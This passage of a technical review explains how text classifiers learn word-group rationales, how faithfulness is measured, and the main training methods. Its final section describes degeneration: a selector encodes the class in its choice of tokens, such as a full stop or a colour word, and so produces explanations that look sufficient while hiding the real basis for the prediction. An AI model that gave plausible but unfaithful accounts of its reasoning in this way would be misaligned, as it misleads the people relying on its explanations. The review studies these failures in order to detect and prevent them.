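# Learning groups of words that explain and support a text classifier's predictions

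## Rationales, feature groups and the meaning of a faithful explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from texts people have already labeled. They store what they learn as millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading those weights why a given review was classified as negative. When a classification has consequences, as in medicine or in court, the people who rely on it need some explanation for it.

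A common form of account is a selection of words from the text itself. Some classifiers produce one in the course of their work: one component selects words, and a second component predicts the class from those words alone. The earlier versions make a single selection per text. More recent versions make several, compute a prediction from each and combine the results into the final answer, and they learn which words go together without any human marking. A short negative review of a beer is enough to introduce the terms:

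> The smell is not bad , but the taste is flat .

The review has 12 tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so the comma and the full stop count. Tokens are the *features* of a text, the units of input that one can keep or remove. A *mask* is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, that records which tokens stay. The mask 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 keeps the ninth and eleventh tokens, "taste" and "flat". In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) write this operation as m ⊙ x, which multiplies the text x by the mask m position by position and so removes every token with a zero.

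### Scoring words afterwards, or selecting them first

*Post-hoc attribution*, the older way to explain a prediction, takes a trained classifier and gives each token an importance score after the prediction is made. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, group the techniques by how they work. Some use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Others alter or delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes, or fit a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour near one text (LIME is the best-known example). Still others pass importance backwards through the network from output to input, or search for an altered input that retains only what the classification needs. For the beer review, any of these might give a high score to "flat", a middling one to "taste" and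 a score near zero to "the". The classifier doesn't use these scores. It used all 12 tokens to reach its prediction, and the scores may misrepresent how it did so.

The alternative is to make the selection a working part of the classifier. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) do this with two networks. The *selector* (they call it the generator) reads the whole text and produces a mask. The *predictor* (their encoder) receives only the tokens that the mask keeps, and outputs the class or score. The kept tokens are the *rationale*, the part of the input offered as the reason for the prediction. Lei and colleagues require the rationale to be short, preferably in connected phrases, and sufficient on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In the example, a good rationale is "taste", "flat". The predictor then never receives the words "not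 bad", so they can affect its output only by influencing the selector, which reads the whole text.

Such a system trains on reviews and their classes, without anyone having marked the reasons in the reviews, so Lei and colleagues call the task unsupervised. The term can mislead because the class labels still supervise the prediction, and only the choice of words is unsupervised. Yue and colleagues contrast this with supervised rationalization, where people have marked the rationales in the training texts, and with a semi-supervised form, where only a small part of the texts is marked. In the supervised form they describe, the predictor uses the full text, so the rationale is a second output and no longer the sole basis for the prediction. The main argument for training without marked rationales is cost. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) hired medical professionals to mark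 the evidence in reports of clinical trials, and one document took 31 minutes on average and cost about 13 dollars.

A *feature group* is a set of tokens that the system keeps, scores or removes as one unit. The beer review has two natural groups:

- "not", "bad", with the mask 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
- "taste", "flat", with the mask 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0

The first group shows why groups are useful. "Bad" alone suggests a negative review and "not" alone suggests very little, but "not bad" is mild praise. In *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), the selector outputs several masks for one text. The predictor runs once on each group, and a weighting module sets how much each prediction counts in a final sum. The model learns the groups from class labels alone, with no marking of which words belong together. A single rationale is the special case of one group. Each group here holds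 2 of the 12 tokens, a *group size* of about 17 per cent. *Coverage* is the share of tokens that lie in at least one group with non-zero weight. If both groups have non-zero weight, coverage is 4 out of 12, or 33 per cent. If groups share tokens, coverage is smaller than the sum of their sizes.

A single rationale of "taste", "flat" shows a reader which words decided the prediction, but not that the review also contained praise or that the classifier weighed it. A single rationale can also mislead when a review repeats its evidence. In a long, enthusiastic beer review in *What made you do this?* (2018), a post-hoc procedure found three sets of words with no token in common, each sufficient for the same positive prediction about aroma. Any of the three would pass as the rationale, but a reader shown only one would think the prediction depended on those words.

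### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that reviews containing "but" tend to be negative, and it calls the beer review negative for this reason. Giving "taste" and "flat" as the explanation would satisfy a reader but misinform them about the model. The correct explanation, "but", would puzzle them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* when it convinces people and *faithful* when it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

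They think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge confidently acts on reasons that played no part in the forecast, whereas an explanation that looked absurd would at least have made the judge wary.

Several popular tests of explanations do not measure faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation is right measures only its plausibility because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with human markings has the same defect, since the markings record what the model ought to have used, and wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Usefulness is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and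 Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

Researchers disagree about whether a selector and predictor are faithful by design. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as inherently faithful because one knows exactly which snippets the predictor used, so they test only how well these rationales agree with human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as post-hoc scores. The stricter view is safer because the design guarantees which tokens the predictor received, but not that the selector picked them as evidence. A selector can even signal its own decision through its choice of tokens (label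 encoding).

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation exists. An explanation is a simplification, so it will differ from the model on some input, and a critic who looks long enough will find one. They would rather state faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. The common measures are at least numerical, so they allow comparison by degree.

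### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues assembled ERASER, a benchmark of seven text collections with human-marked rationales, and defined two measures of faithfulness for it. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the full text x. Let r be the selected tokens, and x \ r the text without them. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x \ r)

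Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the selected words remain, so a *low* value is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected words are removed and the rest stay, so a *high* value is good. Suppose the classifier gives the full beer review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The table shows the results for three selections, using invented probabilities.

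| Selected tokens | p, selection alone | p, selection removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "taste", "flat" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| all four | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The group "taste", "flat" scores well on both measures. The group "not", "bad" has negative comprehensiveness because removing this praise makes the classifier more certain that the review is negative. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the selection was supposed to be the reason for the prediction. For a group, it can be the correct result, since a faithful explanation may include evidence against the predicted class.

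In the third row, removing all four tokens gives a lower comprehensiveness score than removing only "taste" and "flat". Without those two words, the praise of the smell pushes the prediction towards positive. With all four gone, nothing pushes it either way, and the probability is one half. The separate effects, 0.60 and −0.05, sum to 0.55, but the score for removing all four is 0.40. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that deletion tests assume linearity, meaning that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They decline to endorse this assumption, which language constantly violates.

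DeYoung and colleagues run the existing model, without retraining it, on texts with words removed, such as "The smell is not bad , but the is ." People don't write such texts, so part of any change in probability may come from the strangeness of the input. The formulas also assume a model that normally takes the whole text as input. A predictor that has only ever received rationales has no natural p(x), so anyone applying the measures to it has to choose which model supplies that number.

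Methods that score every token, instead of selecting some, need a way to turn the scores into a selection first. DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in the collection. To rely less on a single cut-off, they also compute each measure for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. This version is known as AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

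### Overlap with what people mark

Plausibility usually means agreement with human markings. For example, a person might mark the four tokens "the taste is flat", while the system selects only "taste" and "flat". Token precision is the share of selected tokens that the person also marked, here 2 out of 2. Token recall is the share of marked tokens that the system selected, here 2 out of 4. *Token F1* is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.67.

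*Intersection over union* (IOU) is the number of tokens two selections share divided by the number in either. Over the whole mask this is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues instead compare unbroken spans and count a match only where the IOU exceeds 0.5. "Taste" and "flat" are not adjacent, so they form two spans of one token each. Each has an IOU of 0.25 with the human span, so neither matches and the IOU F1 is zero. The same selection thus scores 0.67, 0.5 or 0 depending on the formula. You and colleagues report plain IOU rather than IOU F1, so their figures are not comparable with those from the original benchmark.

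A third measure, for token scores, is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a method ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones. Groups that contain counter-evidence score badly on all of these measures. A person asked why the beer review is negative would leave "not bad" unmarked, so a system that reported using those words would lose points.

### Beer reviews and MultiRC

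One of the two collections that recur in this literature comes from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012). It contains 1,586,259 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's feel, look, smell and taste, and the beer overall. For 1,000 of the reviews (9,245 sentences), the researchers also obtained labels for the aspect each sentence discusses. They first tried anonymous crowd workers, who agreed with the researchers' own labels in only about 30 per cent of cases. They then recruited two people who could answer questions about beer, and these two agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

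Lei and colleagues used the collection to test rationales. They rescaled the star ratings to run from 0 to 1, trained models to predict them, and measured precision as the share of selected words that fall inside sentences about the right aspect. Pairs of ratings have an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, so a model can predict the smell rating quite well from words about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which the other ratings are poor predictors of that aspect's rating. They left out taste because its rating stayed too closely tied to the overall score. Later researchers used different versions of the data, and results are comparable only where the versions match. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) uses a subset of 220,000 reviews, and *FR* (2022), a paper on a selector and predictor that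 share an encoder, replaces the ratings with positive and negative classes.

The sentence labels also show which sentences discuss an aspect but not which words justify the rating, so selecting only commas from those sentences would give perfect precision.

The other collection, MultiRC, comes from *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018). It tests reading comprehension with over 6,500 questions that require information from more than one sentence. The questions cover more than 1,000 paragraphs, from school science to news and fiction. For the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues made each example from a passage, a question and one candidate answer, and the classifier must judge the answer true or false. This version has 24,029 training examples, 3,214 validation examples and 4,848 test examples, with about 303 tokens per passage. Human markings cover 17.4 per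 cent of the training text, and in a check on 99 documents the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.73.

MultiRC suits the study of groups because it is designed so that the evidence is spread over several sentences. However, the sentences are marked for each question rather than for each answer, so a true and a false answer to the same question share the same markings. The markings therefore show which sentences are relevant, but not whether they support or contradict a given answer.

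Early results on MultiRC also show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. In 2019 DeYoung and colleagues scored the tokens of one BERT-based classifier in several ways. Attention weights, which the network uses to average over tokens, agreed better with the human markings than LIME did (AUPRC 0.244 against 0.208). But LIME scored higher on averaged comprehensiveness, at 0.213 against 0.036 for attention, which was barely above the 0.029 for random scores.

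## Learning one rationale with a selector and a predictor

At the start of training, the selector picks words more or less at random, and the predictor has to learn from those words. The system then compares the prediction with the class or rating attached to the text. The selector learns which words matter only from this comparison and from some general preferences about what a rationale should look like.

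### The objective

Lei and colleagues combine the two in one cost. For a text with rating y and a mask z, it is

cost(z) = (prediction from the kept tokens − y)² + λ₁ · (number of kept tokens) + λ₂ · (number of breaks)

The first term is the prediction loss, a squared error because Lei and colleagues' labels are ratings between 0 and 1. Later classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The constant λ₁ sets the penalty for length, and λ₂ sets the penalty for breaks, which are points where the mask switches between 0 and 1 from one token to the next. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. The table applies these penalties to the review "The smell is not bad , but the taste is flat .", with λ₁ at 0.0003.

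| Kept tokens | Number kept | Breaks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taste", "flat" | 2 | 4 | 10λ₁ = 0.0030 |
| "taste", "is", "flat" | 3 | 2 | 7λ₁ = 0.0021 |
| "not", "bad" | 2 | 2 | 6λ₁ = 0.0018 |
| all 12 | 12 | 0 | 12λ₁ = 0.0036 |

Adding the word "is", which expresses no opinion, makes the rationale longer but lowers the penalty by 30 per cent, because it joins two fragments into a phrase. If the penalty did not count breaks, it would be lower for the two separate words. The phrase has the lower penalty whenever λ₂ exceeds half of λ₁.

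"Not bad" has the lowest penalty in the table, so only the prediction loss can steer the selector away from it. Suppose the true rating is 0.3, and the predictor outputs 0.35 from "taste is flat" and 0.6 from "not bad". The squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.09, or 0.0046 and 0.0918 with the penalties added. The penalties are small enough that a clear difference in prediction error outweighs them.

They also depend on the length of the text. Here, the penalty for keeping all 12 tokens is only slightly larger than for keeping two separate ones. The average beer review has about 145 words, and the penalty for keeping them all would be 0.0435. That is five times the mean squared error of Lei and colleagues' best full-text network (0.0087), so on real reviews the penalty considerably favors shorter selections.

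### Estimating a gradient from sampled masks

Training moves each weight of a network a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. This works for the predictor's weights but not for the selector's. The selector outputs a probability of keeping each token, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. A small change to a selector weight changes the probabilities slightly but almost always leaves the mask the same, so the loss doesn't change and its derivative is zero.

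The average cost over all possible masks does have a useful derivative. However, a text of 12 tokens has 4,096 possible masks, and one of 145 words has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues get round this with an identity from reinforcement learning, where the method goes by the name REINFORCE:

derivative of E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) · derivative of log p(z | x)]

Here E is the average over masks drawn from the selector, and p(z | x) is the probability the selector assigns to mask z for text x. The right-hand side is an average, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it.

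The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the selector keeps the word "flat" with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.01 with the word and 0.09 without it. The selector computes the probability from an underlying score (a logit). The true derivative of the average cost with respect to that score is −0.02, so training should raise the score. A sample that includes "flat" gives an estimate of +0.005, which would lower the score, and a sample without it gives −0.045. These average to −0.02, but half of all samples give an estimate with the wrong sign. In a real review, the same cost is also used for about 145 such decisions at once, and it doesn't separate the effect of "flat" from the effects of the other words in the sample.

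The method still worked on the beer reviews. When the selector kept about 7 per cent of the words to predict the smell rating, 95.1 per cent of the words it kept were in sentences about smell. This precision was 88.4 per cent for words chosen by their attention weights and 21.6 per cent for a linear model over single words and word pairs. For palate, the feel of the beer in the mouth, the three figures were 80.2, 65.3 and 24.9 per cent. The selector in these results takes its earlier choices into account at each token. A simpler version that decides on each token separately came within two percentage points on every aspect. In both versions, precision was poor during the first passes through the data and rose only after a period of exploration.

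Lei and colleagues also tried the method on AskUbuntu, a forum for computer questions, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Ranking by rationales that contained about a third of the text gave a mean average precision of 55.6 on the test set, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies and 60.0 for the titles. The rationales often contained error messages, which are useful for matching and rarely appear in titles.

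### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

Most later work replaces REINFORCE with a differentiable mask. The most common method comes from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016). For each token, the selector outputs one score for keeping it and one for dropping it. The system adds random noise to each score, computed as −ln(−ln u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes the option with the higher total. Because this noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each option is chosen with exactly the probability that the two scores imply. The randomness is now an outside input, and the rest of the calculation is an ordinary function of the selector's weights.

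Taking the higher total is still a jump from 0 to 1, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. If k and d are the noisy scores for keeping and dropping, the soft mask value is

s = exp(k/τ) / (exp(k/τ) + exp(d/τ))

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how close s is to 0 or 1. If k exceeds d by 1, s is 0.55 when τ is 5, 0.73 when τ is 1 and 0.99995 when τ is 0.1.

A soft mask alone would not fully hide the words left out of the rationale, since the predictor can still use a token with a value of 0.45. The *straight-through* version therefore gives the predictor a hard mask of zeros and ones, but calculates the derivative as though the predictor had received the soft mask. This gives every token its own derivative, whereas REINFORCE has only one number for the whole mask. Even a dropped token gets a derivative, because the derivative measures how the loss would change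 if a little of that token were restored.

The drawback is that the derivative is biased. It belongs to a calculation that the system did not perform, so it can be wrong even on average. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance (*Beyond ReinMax*, 2026, a paper on gradient estimators of this kind). The variance increases because the derivative of s with respect to k, which is s(1 − s)/τ, becomes much more uneven. At a temperature of 5 it is about 0.05, whether the two noisy scores are equal or differ by 1. At 0.1 it is 2.5 when they are equal and 0.0005 when they differ by 1, so a few near-ties supply almost all of the gradient. Jang and colleagues designed the distribution so that one can lower the temperature gradually during training, and this is now normal practice.

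### HardKuma and a target for length

In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov wanted a gradient without this bias. They draw each mask value from a distribution that they call HardKuma, which produces exact zeros and exact ones but also values in between. For each token the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. A draw then takes three steps:

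1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a). This is a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 but never reaches either end.
2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

With a and b both at 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives t = −0.06, which becomes 0, so the token is dropped. A u of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a u of 0.9 gives 1.08, which becomes 1. Over many draws, about 16 per cent of the values are exactly 0, 21 per cent are exactly 1 and the rest lie in between. The mask value changes smoothly with a and b except at the two cut-off points, which a draw hits with probability zero, so ordinary derivatives can be used.

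The probability of an exact zero also has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept tokens is the sum of one minus that probability over all tokens in the text. Bastings and colleagues can therefore set the share of text they want to keep instead of searching for a λ that produces it. During training, λ rises while the expected share is above the target and falls while it is below. When they tried the same method with sampled zeros and ones and REINFORCE, training became unstable and the model sometimes kept every word.

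On the beer reviews, HardKuma selected the same share of words as a reimplementation of the earlier method, but more of its words lay in the right sentences. Precision rose from 94.8 to 98.1 per cent for look, from 95.1 to 96.8 for smell and from 80.5 to 89.8 for palate. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in five classes from very negative to very positive, HardKuma reached 45.8 per cent accuracy with about 40 per cent of the words, compared with 42.2 for the REINFORCE version and 47.4 for a model given the full text.

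However, a HardKuma rationale can include a word only partially. At test time, if a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a token, the model uses the expected fraction. The predictor then receives a scaled-down version of the word's embedding, but the highlighted text doesn't show the reader how much it was scaled down.

### The information bottleneck

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) controls length by changing the objective instead. It uses the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data that keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so the method optimises a bound on the objective. The bound includes a *prior*, a probability of keeping each unit that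 the designer fixes in advance. Lowering the prior gives shorter rationales.

In the usual form of such a bound, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selector's probability of keeping a unit from the prior, which is zero when the two agree. With a prior of 0.2, the penalty is 1.15 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.18 for a probability of 0.01, so selecting almost nothing is also penalized, though less than selecting too much. The objective of Lei and colleagues does not penalize an empty mask, so training can easily end up there when the predictor has not yet learned anything from the words it receives.

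Paranjape and colleagues select whole sentences rather than tokens, which suits long documents whose evidence is in a few sentences. The beer review above is a single sentence, so their model would have to keep or drop all of it.

### FRESH: selecting without joint training

All of these methods train the selector and the predictor together, and each network learns from the other's mistakes. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid this with a procedure called FRESH. It trains up to three separate models:

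1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score the tokens. Any scoring method will do, including the post-hoc ones. Jain and colleagues use attention weights or gradients.
2. Turn the scores into a selection of fixed length. This can be a simple rule or a second model that learns to imitate the rule.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the selected text alone, with the original class labels.

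For the beer review, suppose the first classifier gives "flat" a score of 0.9, "taste" 0.5, "bad" 0.4, "not" 0.3, the "is" before "flat" 0.1 and every other token zero. With a budget of 20 per cent, FRESH keeps two tokens. If it takes the highest-scoring tokens wherever they occur, it keeps "taste" and "flat". If it takes the unbroken span with the highest total score, it keeps "is flat", and the text passed to the new classifier doesn't show that the reviewer was writing about the taste.

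FRESH doesn't need to pass gradients through a mask, so it needs neither REINFORCE nor its replacements. It also has no λ to tune. Jain and colleagues compared it with joint training on five collections. All the models used BERT, a pretrained language network from 2018, or a closely related model. The scores below are macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, with the lowest and highest of five runs in brackets. Each entry is for the best variant of its method.

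| Collection | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

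FRESH comes close to the full-text score on most of the collections and usually varies much less between runs. The comparison slightly favours FRESH, because its column shows the best of four variants and the joint method's shows the best of two. That difference is unlikely to explain the joint method's spread on the film-review sentences, from 0.47 to 0.84. Jain and colleagues found that the jointly trained models often drifted towards selecting the whole text or nothing, and had to cut the models' selections to the required length before scoring them.

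In the same experiments, HardKuma scored below the REINFORCE method on all four collections where Jain and colleagues report a HardKuma score, the reverse of the 2019 result. It scored only 0.44 on MultiRC. They trained only the top two layers of BERT, and suggest that blanking out words in the input may harm a network whose lower layers cannot adapt. The ranking of the gradient methods evidently depends on the network they are used with.

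FRESH guarantees only that the final classifier had access to no tokens other than the selected ones. This holds even if the scores from the first step explain the first classifier poorly, because the first classifier doesn't make the prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't explain why these tokens were selected and not others, or how the final classifier gets from the tokens to the class. Because the scores come from a classifier that processes the whole text, the choice of tokens can depend on words outside the rationale.

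People also classified 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions from the rationales alone, with three people judging each. On the film reviews, they were right 92 per cent of the time with unbroken spans from FRESH and 84 per cent with random spans of the same length. On MultiRC, they were right 69 per cent of the time with FRESH's spans, 65 per cent with random spans, and 87 per cent with passages marked by human annotators. So on this harder task, FRESH's spans were only slightly more useful to people than random ones, even though the classifier did almost as well with them as with the full passage.

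### Self-training: one model that marks its own reasons

Brinner and Zarrieß use a single network that reads the whole text and, in one pass, predicts the class and outputs a separate mask for each class. Because the network predicts from the full text rather than the masked text, it avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with hiding most of the text. However, it lacks FRESH's guarantee that the prediction uses only the selected words.

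To train the masks, the network makes two altered copies of the text for each correct class. One copy fades the words outside the mask towards a blank, and the other fades the words inside it. Both go back through the same network. The loss is low when the network still predicts the class from the first copy and gives it a probability below a set threshold on the second. This loss adjusts only the part of the calculation that produced the mask. The classifier learns from unaltered texts, so it can't adapt to its own rationales. Because the fading is gradual, every step has a derivative and training needs no sampling.

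Another change favours longer phrases. For each token the network outputs a weight and a width, and the width determines how much of the weight spreads to neighbouring tokens. Training steers the width towards 3, at which a token passes 72 per cent of its weight to a token one place away and 26 per cent to a token two places away. A strong weight on "flat" would raise the weight of "is" and, to a lesser extent, "taste". Brinner and Zarrieß report that the older penalty on breaks was ineffective in their tests, because raising it soon led the model to select everything or nothing.

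They tested the system on 2,000 film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species, where the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. The baseline in the table is their own BERT version of Lei and colleagues' method. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over selections of 5 to 95 per cent of the tokens.

| Measure | Film reviews: joint training | Film reviews: self-training | INAS: joint training | INAS: self-training |
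|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification F1 | 0.930 | 0.975 | 0.753 | 0.777 |
| Agreement with human marking (AUPRC) | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.210 | 0.851 | 0.367 | 0.697 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.024 | −0.029 | −0.052 | 0.088 |

A standard classifier scored 0.965 and 0.776, so the masks did not reduce accuracy. The large gain in comprehensiveness needs careful interpretation, because the training loss rewards selecting words whose removal lowers the probability of the class, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. The joint method has no such term in its loss. Sufficiency was worse on INAS. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that a few informative words scattered across the text score well on sufficiency, and that their method's preference for long phrases works against such selections.

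The agreement with human marking also depended partly on human help. Training used no marked rationales, but after each pass through the data the researchers compared the masks with human markings on a validation set to decide which version of the model to keep. Someone without marked texts could not repeat that step.

### Learning rationales from a teacher

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, address a basic difficulty of the joint design. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor can't learn until the selector is competent. They call this a "chicken and egg" problem and expect it to be worse for small networks. Their remedy, first published in January 2026, is to let a small system learn from a larger one that has already been trained.

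Both systems have a selector and a predictor and use straight-through Gumbel-softmax, with a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. The length penalty is the squared difference between the number of kept tokens and a target, here 10 per cent of the text. The small system, or student, minimises a weighted sum:

loss = 0.3 · (its own prediction loss and length penalty) + 0.7 · (its distance from the teacher)

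The distance has two parts. One compares the student's soft mask with the teacher's, token by token, and the other compares their class probabilities. Both parts depend on the temperature, so the student first matches a blurred version of the teacher's choices, then sharper versions as training proceeds.

The text experiments use IMDB film reviews, each cut or padded to 256 tokens. The teacher is a standard BERT, and the students are two smaller versions, BERT Small and BERT Mini. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs.

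| Network | Full text | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

With a teacher, both students do better on a tenth of the text than they did on all of it without one. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher passes on predictive patterns that the small full-text models fail to find. But they did not train a full-text student with a teacher, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from rationales and how much from having any teacher. The table also gives only modest support to the idea that small networks struggle to learn rationales, since BERT Mini without a teacher lost just 1.4 points when restricted to a tenth of the text.

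The stronger evidence comes from images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, selecting 15 per cent of the image patches lowered a small vision network's score from 0.981 to 0.889, and adding a teacher raised it to 0.968. Copying only the teacher's masks gave 0.967, while copying only its class probabilities gave 0.702. Dropping the student's own objective, so that it learned purely by imitation, also gave 0.967. This imitation-only setup resembles FRESH, where the selection also comes from a model trained beforehand. For a still smaller network, the gap between imitation alone and the full method was slightly wider, at 0.928 against 0.936.

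Dai and Goebel judge rationales only by accuracy at a fixed length. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they do not accept agreement with human markings as an objective measure. But a selector can also score well on accuracy by encoding the class in its choice of tokens. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this risk and argue that imitating a teacher gives the student less freedom to learn such a code. That would help only if the teacher's masks don't contain one themselves, which their experiments do not test.

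## When a selected text does not explain the prediction

A predictor that receives only the selected words seems to guarantee a faithful explanation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), describe the guarantee as a "certification of exclusion": a token outside the rationale makes no contribution to the prediction. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

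1. The predictor receives the selected tokens and nothing else.
2. So no other token contributes to the prediction.
3. The predictor can be accurate only if the selected tokens are evidence for the class.
4. Training lowers the prediction error, so it leads the selector to the best evidence in the text.

If all these steps held, an accurate prediction from "taste" and "flat" would show that these words are the reason the beer review counts as negative. The first step holds for any system whose mask contains only zeros and ones, if the mask applies to the words themselves and not to vectors that a network has already computed from the whole text. The second step doesn't follow from the first, because a token outside the rationale can still influence the selector's choice. The last two steps can also fail, as the following cases show.

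### Encoding the label in the choice of tokens

Suppose the selector reads the beer review, determines that it is negative, and keeps only the final full stop. It keeps only a comma from every positive review. The predictor learns that a full stop means negative and a comma means positive, so it is right whenever the selector is. The rationale "." is short and sufficient for the prediction, but it does not explain why the review was classified as negative.

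A mask can hold more than enough information for such a code. A binary label needs only one bit, and a mask that keeps 2 of 12 tokens has 66 possible values, or about 6 bits. Two masks of this size have 4,356 combinations, or about 12 bits, so a model with several groups can encode more, although a predictor that scores each group separately receives only one mask at a time. Codes are also possible when the selected words must form a connected phrase. In a review of 145 words, an unbroken phrase of 14 words can begin in 132 places, which gives about 7 bits.

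The usual penalties even favour the code. With the settings that Lei and colleagues used for beer reviews, the penalty is 0.0009 for keeping the final full stop and 0.0021 for keeping "taste is flat". If both masks lead to the correct class, the full stop has the lower total loss.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features, then the best solution to the joint objective selects at most one feature per input. When the class is uncertain, different masks can represent different degrees of confidence.

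In their most striking example, L2X, a selector and predictor trained together, had to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel out of 784. It was right 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a model given the whole image. One pixel's value can't identify a digit, so nearly all of the information must have come from which pixel the selector chose.

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure *degeneration*. To look for it, they trained the method of Lei and colleagues on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance, with a penalty on rationales of more than three pieces or 20 per cent of the words. The selector tended to keep colour words. In a positive review that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), it kept "dark-brown/black color". Most of these texts begin with the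 colour, so the selector could divide the colour words into two sets and use one for each class. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the full text. This suggests degeneration but does not prove it, because colour may be weak but real evidence if reviewers prefer dark beers.

### Predicting from the words left over

The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the class from the words outside the rationale. The selector has to make this difficult. Its cost includes the extra term

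max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

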